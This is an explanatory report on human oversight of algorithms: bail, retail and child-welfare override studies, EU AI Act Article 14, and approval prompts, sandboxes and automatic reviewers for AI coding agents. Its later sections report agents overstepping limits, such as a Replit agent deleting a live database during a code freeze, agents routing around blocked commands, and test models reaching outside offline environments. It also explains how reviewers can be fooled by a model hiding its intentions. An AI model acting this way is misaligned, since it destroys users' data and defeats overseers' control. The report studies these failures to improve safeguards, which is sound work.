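| What the worker saw | Correct score | Share screened in |
|---|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label | All reports with the label | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label | Too low for the label | 57% |
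| Score of 11 to 15 | Higher than shown | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | As shown or lower | About 30% |

Workers were best at spotting scores that were too low. When a report should have had the mandatory label, they screened it in about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

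The workers also took the tool into account. They screened in about 45 percent of reports both before and after its launch, probably because the county could investigate only so many, but they chose different reports. Among reports whose correct score earned the mandatory label, or would have if the tool had existed, the share screened in rose from 58 percent before the launch to 71 percent after it.

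The investigations give some evidence that the workers had found real problems. Among screened-in reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. This check isn't fully independent, because the social workers who decided whether to open a case may have relied on much of the same information.

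The 57 percent figure is harder to interpret. Workers overrode 43 percent of the labels that the fault had produced, compared with 34 percent of all such labels, so they distinguished the faulty labels from the others, but not sharply. Some of the wrongly labelled families may still have needed a visit, because a correct removal score of 17 is high and a caller may have described something that no score captures.

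The study's benchmark is the corrected score, so it shows that people can compensate for a broken tool but not that they can improve on a working one. The workers may not have noticed that the scores were wrong. They could still look up the family's records, where the missing history appeared correctly, and they had made these decisions for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether staff hired after the launch would do as well. They also thought that showing workers the inputs behind each score might have exposed the fault, or might have discouraged them from checking the original records.

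### Car parts that buyers refused to drop

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested overrides of a tool that was working as intended. An American car parts retailer used the tool to flag products that were selling too poorly to justify their shelf space. It forecast demand for each product in each store from data including local car registrations, the weather and past sales. The retailer's buyers rejected more than half of the tool's recommendations and kept the products.

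George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a 12-month experiment covering more than 30,000 products. A retailer followed its buyers' overrides of automated recommendations in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random. The stores that followed the overrides were 5.77 percent less profitable.

For products new to the market, however, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23 percent. A new part has no sales history to forecast from. Owners of cars under warranty usually get parts through a dealership, which buys them from the manufacturer, so manufacturers are the first to learn which parts are in demand. Interviews showed that the buyers often picked up this information in conversations with suppliers. The overrides lowered profitability overall because they did harm on mature and declining parts, which were the great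 majority.

The retailer could earn more by accepting overrides only for new products. Suppose the stores that follow the tool earn $100, including $5 from new products. With overrides, new products earn $6.15, but the total falls to $94.23, so older products must have dropped from $95 to about $88. If the retailer still followed the tool for older products, it would earn $101.15. It could easily enforce this rule because it knows in advance which products are new. Kesavan and Kushwaha suggested a related division of labour, in which buyers choose what the company stocks and the algorithm decides which stores get it.

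People also override forecasts for reasons unrelated to accuracy. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a later study of stocking decisions. Managers' judgment helped when the model had little past data. But 37 percent of their overrides for independently owned stores were to stock less, compared with 7 percent for company stores. The managers were following the independent owners' preferences, and often left out products that would probably have sold.

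### Missing outcomes in bail decisions

The retailer could compare the same product in stores that kept it and stores that dropped it, but a court can't make that comparison for a defendant. If a judge detains someone until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court, just as nobody learns whether a declined payment was fraudulent. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

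Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 miss a court date or get arrested again, a misconduct rate of 15 percent. An algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 of the same people, 9 of whom did so. The judge jailed the other ten, so how they would have behaved if released is unknown. If none of them had committed misconduct, the algorithm's rate would be 9 in 80, or 11 percent. If all of them had, it would be 19 in 80, or 24 percent. The algorithm could therefore do better or worse than the judge.

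Filling the gap with the outcomes of released defendants who had the same risk score doesn't solve the problem, because the judge may have detained those ten for something the score left out, such as a threat to a witness. In that case, they were more dangerous than the released defendants with the same score.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, using 37,855 cases before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's software scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone with the top score for a new arrest, about 16 percent of cases. Judges overrode 54 percent of the recommendations to detain and 12 percent of those to release, or 18 percent overall.

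Two judges can disagree with the software for different reasons. One may simply be stricter and prefer to detain more people. The other may rank the defendants differently. To isolate the ranking, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

A positive difference means the judge chose worse than the algorithm would have. Misconduct rates were more suitable for this comparison because the law in this city allowed judges to consider only the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest. Judges also weigh punishment and deterrence at sentencing, so a low misconduct rate wouldn't be enough to show that a sentencing decision was good.

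The algorithm's misconduct rate was still hard to measure because it depended on how defendants the judges had detained would have behaved if released. Judges in this court received cases more or less at random within each shift, so each saw a similar mix of defendants. If a judge had released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would have shown the rate for the whole mix. Some judges came close to that but most did not, so the researchers plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against the judge's release rate and extended the line to a release rate of 100 percent. They repeated this for defendants below different risk score cutoffs.

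Without the random assignment, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0 to 98 percent of judges doing worse than the algorithm, depending on the assumptions made about detained defendants.

### How the judges compared with the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. The 90 percent figure also appears in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

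They also estimated that 69 percent of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. This figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 percent to nearly 100 percent.

It also implies, strangely, that the judges detained people who were safer than those they released. The judges released 83 percent of defendants, of whom 15.9 percent got into trouble, but an estimated 14.7 percent of all defendants would have got into trouble if everyone had been released. For both figures to be true, the rate among the detained defendants would have to be only about 9 percent. Another way of drawing the line puts the overall figure at 13.5 percent, which would make the detained group's rate about 2 percent. That is hard to believe, and suggests that the line may bend where there are few judges.

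The comparison with the algorithm depends less on such guesses, because judges released 88 percent of the people the algorithm would have released. The researchers also used a more cautious method, which extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else. They still found that at least 87 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. The result was similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes.

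The better judges overrode about as often as the others, and in similar kinds of cases. Experience, political party and a law degree made no clear difference. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

The better and weaker judges did differ in how they used facts that the algorithm left out. The judges received a report that also listed the defendant's address, the details of the charges and any aggravating factors, such as a danger to a victim. They usually decided from this report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The researchers built a model that predicted judges' decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed these predictions and the weaker judges did worse, so whatever else they considered had helped the better judges and hurt the weaker ones.

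Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk, and too little to aggravating factors. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, which did not reduce misconduct. In a survey, they rated demographic factors such as race as more important than the better judges did. The better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

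These differences in skill were fairly stable. A judge's results in the first half of the period predicted those in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after the researchers allowed for chance. But the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best tenth reliably, so the city couldn't simply have reserved overrides for them.

### Later findings from other courts

An algorithm does not always forecast better than a person. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, discusses the first randomized field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool, followed them 70 percent of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see them. A later analysis of the trial found that the tool's recommendations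 were harsher than necessary and produced more false positives than the judges did alone. If the judges had always followed the tool, they might have required cash bail from more people who posed little risk.

The review also covers sentencing in Virginia, where judges could depart from a tool's advice. Their departures favoured some defendants based on age, marital status and employment, but Black defendants received longer sentences. Some of these departures may reflect legitimate aims, such as mercy towards the young. The racial pattern is more worrying, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest bias may explain it. The tool's influence shrank over time.

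They conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and they found no sign that judges rely on the scores too much. Most of this research covers simple scoring tools in a few American jurisdictions, so it is weak evidence of how judges would respond to a more accurate or more persuasive system.

### Private information, automation bias and inconsistency

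Overrides should help when people have private information, or relevant facts that the software lacks. Two kinds of error can outweigh this advantage. One is automation bias, in which people accept automated advice without noticing evidence against it. They may act on a false warning, or fail to act because no warning came. The other is inconsistent discretion, in which people override the advice for reasons that vary from day to day or have little to do with the outcome.

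Automation bias doesn't explain the main results of the three studies. The buyers and judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to drop a product or detain a defendant, and the hotline workers treated reports very differently even when the displayed score was the same. They may have shown a weaker form of the bias, since they were slow to discount scores that were too high. But the need for a supervisor's approval would have had a similar effect, and the study can't separate the two.

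These results may depend on the kind of task. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on automation bias concerns aircraft cockpits, medical diagnosis and control rooms, where a person could in principle check what is currently true. In forecasting tasks, people more often ignore good advice after seeing it fail. All three studies were about forecasts, so they don't show that automation bias is rare in general. Complex tasks and time pressure tend to make it worse.

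People can also follow advice without trusting it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) examines a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. One explanation is that a recommendation makes a decision less risky for the judge, who can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. Elections seem to have a related effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote and soon returned to normal, while misconduct barely changed.

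Private information plausibly explains the good results. The buyers had heard from suppliers about new parts, the call workers could see records that the faulty tool had missed, and the better judges used details in the report. But having the information was not enough, since all the judges received the same kind of report and most of them made worse decisions by using the extra details.

Inconsistent use of discretion explains that result, and the judges' overreaction to unrelated crimes is direct evidence of it. The retail experiment is less clear. The buyers may have kept older products on a whim or because they consistently preferred a full range of parts. Either would have reduced profits, but training might correct a consistent preference more easily than a whim.

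The quality of the buyers' overrides depended on the product, while the quality of the judges' overrides depended more on the judge. An organization can use a simple rule to limit overrides to certain kinds of cases. To limit them to certain people, it needs a record of each person's past overrides and their outcomes, and even a court with 37,855 cases could not produce a reliable record.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

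Many laws permit automated decisions only if a person oversees them. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such laws, proposals and official guidelines from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasized human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green argues that most evidence shows people can't do what these policies ask of them. They accept bad recommendations and reject good ones. Explaining how an algorithm reached its answer can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. The job is also inherently difficult, because governments adopt an algorithm for predicting better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge when it is wrong.

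Green's second objection is that the promise of oversight makes people too comfortable with a poor system and shifts the blame when it fails. In his example from Detroit, police arrested a man after an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed careless detectives, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green argues that the chief and the vendors bear more of the responsibility because they chose to use the system.

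Green finds a contradiction in a ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court allowed judges to consult a risk score at sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence, and it upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence.

The Allegheny hotline is a difficult case for this argument. Green quotes the county's claim that its tool would have "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers use their own discretion, and he treats such claims as false comfort. Yet when the tool went wrong, the workers corrected many of its errors, and Green acknowledges the study by De-Arteaga and colleagues as contrary evidence. The study only partly supports the county, though, because the workers don't appear to have discovered the fault. Their corrections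 helped in individual cases but didn't fix the cause, as with the successful appeals against Meta's ban on the police cartoon.

Defenders of oversight could also argue that overrides are worth keeping in case the software fails, even if they make ordinary decisions slightly worse. Suppose overrides raise misconduct by 2.4 points while the software works, as in the bail study, and lower it by 5 points while it is faulty. They would then reduce misconduct overall only if the software were faulty more than about a third of the time (2.4 / 7.4). If the fault were more dangerous and overrides prevented 50 points of harm, that threshold would fall to just under 5 percent.

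This calculation leaves out any value a human decision has in itself. A defendant may have a legitimate interest in a hearing before someone who can listen and make an exception. Green recognizes this interest but doubts people can protect it well while an algorithm draws their attention to the factors it measures.

The results for new car parts and the best judges are evidence that people can improve on an algorithm, but they don't justify a law that assumes people always do. Green's proposal would instead require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. Trials like the retailer's could provide that evidence. The public would have to review and approve the plan before the agency could start. Green also considers some methods promising enough to test further, such as asking people to make a preliminary decision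 before they see the algorithm's answer.

This would be slow, and an agency whose algorithm clearly outperformed its staff might have to wait while they kept making worse decisions. A trial also can't cover every future fault. Few agencies, for example, would have thought to test what call workers do when a database returns zeros.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains a broad requirement of the kind Green criticizes. It applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many uses of AI in employment, credit and law enforcement. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, or specify measures for the organization that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate,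 the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The words "in a safe state" matter for systems that act in the physical world. A robotaxi that responds to a stop command by stopping in the middle of a junction may block an ambulance.

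An additional rule applies to systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this rule for police, migration, border control and asylum uses if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Such a check might have prevented the arrest in Detroit, but a government could waive it for that kind of police use.

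Article 14 gives people the power to override without requiring anyone to show that their overrides improve decisions. The bail judges already had this power, and most used it badly. Awareness of automation bias would not have helped them much either, since their main problem was departing from good advice. The evidence better supports the requirement to understand the system's limits. Following the retail study, for example, a provider could tell its customers that the forecasts are weak for new products and that staff should concentrate their overrides there.

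None of this is binding yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act as part of a package of changes to EU digital law. Parliament approved the final version by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). It came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the old deadline (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and the national bodies needed to check compliance running late.

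The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, according to the law firm Steptoe, and Article 14 is in the second. The Commission's consolidated text has no amendments marked in Article 14 itself. The article will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess credit, and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into products such as medical devices and machinery. Leaseurope, an association of leasing companies, and the National Law Review both say these fixed dates replace the original one.

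## Approval prompts and command lists for AI agents

People who program with an AI agent may face dozens or hundreds of permission requests a day, often in the middle of other work, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Each request asks whether the agent may take one step, such as running a command or connecting to the internet. Refusing a request prevents that step before it can do any harm, but this safeguard works only if the user reads the request.

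### The prompt and the settings around it

In the manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command and up to four answers. The user can approve the command once, approve all commands of that kind, switch to automatic review or refuse. A refusal without a note normally stops the agent, but according to Anthropic, if the user adds a note, the agent continues and takes it into account. Users can also interrupt the agent while it works.

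In Claude Code, permission to edit files lasts until the session ends, but permission to run a kind of command carries over to later sessions in the same project. Users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, can approve an action once or for the rest of the session.

A permanent permission can become outdated. Suppose a user lets an agent run a publishing script that sends pages to a test site. If a colleague later points the script at the live site, the old permission still applies. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis of 21 proposed designs and five commercial agents, in which Michael and Roesner found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation.

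Codex asks for approval less often because it also runs in a sandbox, a set of operating-system restrictions on what a program can reach. By default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can read and edit files and run commands in the project folder, but it must ask before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. It can also ask before it acts through a connected app, which matters more for office work. It always asks if the app labels the action as destructive, so this protection depends on the app's maker labelling actions correctly.

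Employers can restrict what users may approve. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from defaults, which they can change during a session. In June 2026, GitHub gave administrators a setting that stops users of its Copilot agent from turning off approval prompts altogether (*Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*, 2026).

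Claude Code has a mode for unattended work that blocks any action that would otherwise need an approval prompt. The job may remain unfinished, but the agent does only what the user's settings already allow.

### One user and ten agents

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions an hour, 10 percent of them need approval, and the user spends 15 seconds on each prompt. The table compares one agent with ten running in parallel.

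| | One agent | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per hour | 200 | 2,000 |
| Prompts per hour | 20 | 200 |
| Time spent answering per hour | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Average time between prompts | 3 minutes | 18 seconds |

With one agent, answering prompts takes a twelfth of the user's time, but an interruption every three minutes makes it hard to do anything else. With ten agents, the user does little but answer prompts, and with twelve, the prompts would fill the whole hour. In practice the load would be somewhat lower, because an agent waiting for an answer makes no new requests, like the robotaxis in the blackout, but idle agents defeat the purpose of running several at once.

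A user with ten agents can make sure they rarely wait by spending 3 seconds on each approval prompt instead of 15, which cuts the work from 50 minutes an hour to 10. The checks become worse, but nothing on the screen shows this.

The hypothetical rate of 10 percent is realistic. In one internal sample at OpenAI, 7.2 percent of actions needed approval. When a reporter for Visual Studio Magazine (2026) tried Microsoft's code editor with its default settings, the agent stopped nine times in one test and 13 times in another.

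### Why commands are harder to block than cards

A shop can block a stolen card because every payment with that card carries the same number, but different commands with the same effect have no common identifier to block. An agent can get rid of a file by deleting it, overwriting it or writing a short program that does either. A rule against the delete command stops only the first of these. The user could add more rules, but the list would never be complete because there are endless ways to write the same operation.

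An agent can get around a command rule without being malicious, because agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026). This behavior is useful when a harmless alternative exists, but less so when the user objected to the outcome and the rule covered only one way of reaching it. Anthropic warns that a rule against a command covers the form the agent usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Such rules still prevent common accidents, and in Claude Code they apply even when the user has turned off approval prompts.

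Unlike a blocklist, an allowlist prompts for or refuses any command that isn't on it, so a forgotten entry causes delay but no damage. The main danger is an entry that is too broad. For example, permission to run any Python command lets an agent do almost anything, because Python is a general-purpose programming language.

Many users let agents run almost any shell command without approval. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand, according to Anthropic. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43 percent had rules for tools like Python that allow nearly as much. If all three figures are shares of active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that allows practically anything. OpenAI found that a "sizable minority" of its own staff allowed all commands that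 begin with "python".

Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* describes the same habit among users of the Cursor programming tool. Instead of building a more detailed allowlist, Cursor's developers put the agent in a sandbox without network access. A sandbox limits what a command can do, however the agent writes it. If the operating system forbids changes outside the project folder, it forbids them for every program the agent starts.

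An agent in a sandbox can still ruin files in the project folder, although programmers usually keep earlier versions. Work that needs the internet requires exceptions, for which OpenAI uses another allowlist, this one of network addresses. The addresses a project needs are far fewer than the commands an agent might write, so this list is easier to keep short.

Such restrictions help least when the agent's job requires the same type of action that could cause harm. An office agent that handles e-mail must be able to send it, and a sandbox can't determine whether a particular message should go to a particular customer. A person or other software has to evaluate the content.

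### Software that answers the prompts

Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub now offer to have a language model answer many of the requests instead of the user. Anthropic calls its version auto mode. Anthropic describes the order in which Claude Code decides about an action:

1. The user's own rules apply first. Broad permissions, such as one for all Python commands, are suspended in this mode.
2. Actions that only read files, and most edits in the project folder, go ahead.
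3. A second model, the classifier, reviews nearly everything else.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user gets prompts again.

The classifier sees the user's messages and most of the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this keeps the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action, and Codex does the same when its reviewer fails. Cloudflare made the opposite choice for its bot model, but a refused command usually delays an agent only a little.

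Users can also override the classifier in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", meaning that the agent must not upload its changes, the classifier treats this as a reason to block the upload. But it rereads the conversation for every decision, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, so the instruction can disappear without anyone noticing. Anthropic therefore recommends a written rule for any restriction that must hold.

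*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for OpenAI's version. Of 10,000 actions in an internal sample, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex then found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Without the reviewer, all 720 would have interrupted someone. If prompts fell by the same proportion for the ten agents in the example, they would produce less than one an hour instead of 200.

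Anthropic made automatic review the default for individual and team plans in August 2026 and has since extended that default to its other plans, with a few exceptions. In October it announced that most of its Claude apps would follow.

### How much users let agents do alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most detailed usage data. It covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

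More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. By Anthropic's count, users with about ten sessions interrupted 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users about 9 percent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures have other possible explanations. Both cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Reaching 750 sessions in the following five months requires about five a day, so the most experienced group consists of very heavy users, who may have been more permissive from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that they may also have given the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

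The reasons for interrupting suggest that safety is seldom the main concern. The most common were to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent) and because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Claude itself classified the interruptions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar order in a survey of 203 developers. Sixty-five percent said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34 percent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

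*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides data from outside the company for comparison. It contains almost 18,000 sessions, mostly with Claude Code, from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The table uses its figures for Claude Code.

| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Turns that users interrupted | 5% (new users) to about 9% (experienced users) | 4.5% |
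| Median length of a turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| Length that one turn in 1,000 exceeded | Under 25 minutes in September 2025, over 45 minutes in early January 2026 | 55 minutes |

Both sources show that most turns are short and a few are very long. The length of a turn can overstate how long an agent runs unattended, because the user may be watching. The longest turns in Anthropic's data became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

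Anthropic found that Claude paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, but Baumann and colleagues found the reverse, with the agent asking in only about 3 percent of turns. The developers in the second study may work differently, and its data are from several months later. Auto mode, which became available in the meantime, encourages the agent to keep working without asking, so it may also have changed the result.

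Users in these logs mostly corrected the agent after it had finished. They objected to the result or asked for changes after about 46 percent of their requests, ten times as often as they interrupted. Correcting the agent afterward works well for code, which users can test and rewrite, but it can't undo a sent message.

Anthropic also looked at 998,481 individual actions by agents its customers had built. It estimated that 73 percent had some human involvement and 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, were irreversible. Claude classified the actions from limited context and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower than 73 percent. Human involvement fell from 87 percent for the simplest tasks to 67 percent for complex ones, where approving each step is harder because there are more of them.

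By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 20 to 40 percent, because it counts sessions by the mode they started in and covers users of all experience levels. It does show that many people chose to have almost no prompts, even though automatic review was already available.

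### Two readings of a 97 percent approval rate

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier post gave the figure as 93 percent. Neither source gives the period covered or the number of prompts, so the difference may not be a real increase.

People may keep approving agents' requests because nearly all of them are fine. Agents mostly ask to run tests, install components or fetch a page, and there is little reason to refuse. People may also have stopped reading the requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than growing trust.

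The approval rate alone can't distinguish careful users from careless ones. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them dangerous. A careful user refuses those five and another 25 because the agent has chosen a clumsy method. A careless user refuses 30 at random and will probably miss all five dangerous ones. Both approve 97 percent. OpenAI's automatic reviewer examines every request it gets and approves 99 percent.

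Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, so they evidently read some requests. But people expect to discuss and improve a plan, while a command is usually a small step towards something they have already asked for. Users who read both with equal care would probably still reject more plans.

Better evidence would come from examining individual decisions. A company could have experts review a random sample of approved commands and count the ones a careful user should have refused. It could measure whether people take longer to review complicated commands than simple ones. It could also insert a request known to be dangerous and see who refuses it.

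Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous permission prompt, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on a coding task in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test was about. During the session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

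This is strong evidence for the second reading, at least in that setting. The testers had no files of their own at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer working on a company's live system. The fall from 17 to 5 percent looks like fatigue, though people who click through prompts quickly may also be the ones who reach 50. Neither objection makes it likely that ordinary users catch most dangerous commands, since they would miss more than half even at three times the testers' rate.

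Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in a survey of developers, 64 percent of whom said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was nearly as high, at 61 percent, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who had not (70 percent against 43 percent). This difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many problems they heard about and how many prompts they saw. The respondents were not a representative sample.

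Approval prompts may fail to protect users who turn them off or can't tell from them what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Problems with user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned off the prompts or otherwise approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files (some cases involved both). For instance, a request to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the program contains. Such reports leave out cases where approval went well, so they can't be used to measure how often prompts fail.

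According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only the command, on a single line. More informative prompts might help. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets. These developers may be more careful in general, but the comparison also gives them something concrete to check.

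### How well the automatic reviewers do

Anthropic showed the same dangerous commands to its classifier, which blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89 percent, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six that the classifier would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands. That is 89.6 percent, 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier blocked alone.

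The classifier performs worse on actions that are less obviously wrong. In an earlier Anthropic test, it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to erase its history. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

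OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3 percent of artificial examples of the same kind of overreach. Trębacz and colleagues caution that it checks only actions that leave the sandbox, and that it isn't reliable against a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. These figures cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety software had flagged, so the rates among all sessions must be far lower. Users also chose the mode themselves, and if they preferred manual approval for risky work, that would explain part of the gap.

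Automatic review is very probably an improvement for users who click through their prompts or turn them off. Anthropic calls it "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But the testers refused only about 17 percent of dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts, so showing fewer prompts may not be enough to make people read the ones that remain. It would help to tell users why the reviewer objected and to test whether they then decide better, but neither company has reported such a test.

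## Stopping AI agents during incidents

An approval prompt can prevent a harmful step, but people also need a way to stop an agent that is already doing damage. In four cases from 2025 and 2026, people often noticed the problem late or tried a control that did not work.

| Case | Limit in place | Who noticed, and when | Control used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | An instruction not to change anything | The user, after the deletion | Backup | The company said one click could restore the data |
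| OpenClaw, February 2026 | An instruction to wait for approval | The user, during the deletions | Messages from a phone, then ending the program | Only ending the program worked |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Sandboxes without open internet access | Hugging Face within days; OpenAI after the attack had ended | Revoking credentials, then shutting down the test and the models | The first attempt held for about two days |
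| Anthropic, disclosed July to September 2026 | Test environments meant to be offline | Anthropic, in one case about seven months later | None | One model stopped by itself |

### Instructions and external controls

An instruction to stop is text in the model's conversation, so it works only if the model receives and follows it. An external control acts on something the agent needs, such as a password, a network connection or the running program. If a database no longer accepts the agent's password, a command to delete records fails regardless of what the model writes.

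Instructions are quick and precise. A user can tell an agent to leave one folder alone without ending the whole job. But instructions are soft constraints, as Daly and colleagues use the term. An external control is a hard constraint only if the agent can't change it or reach the same resource another way. External controls can also have bugs, as Cloudflare's kill switch did.

### The Replit database

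Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs programs. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the agent deleted his live database during this code freeze. The lost data covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream.

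The freeze was only an instruction, and Lemkin already knew it was unreliable. In a post quoted in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, he described the agent as "constantly ignoring code freezes" even before the deletion. Giving the agent read-only access to the database would have enforced the freeze. An instruction to stop would have come too late, because deleting a database can take a single command.

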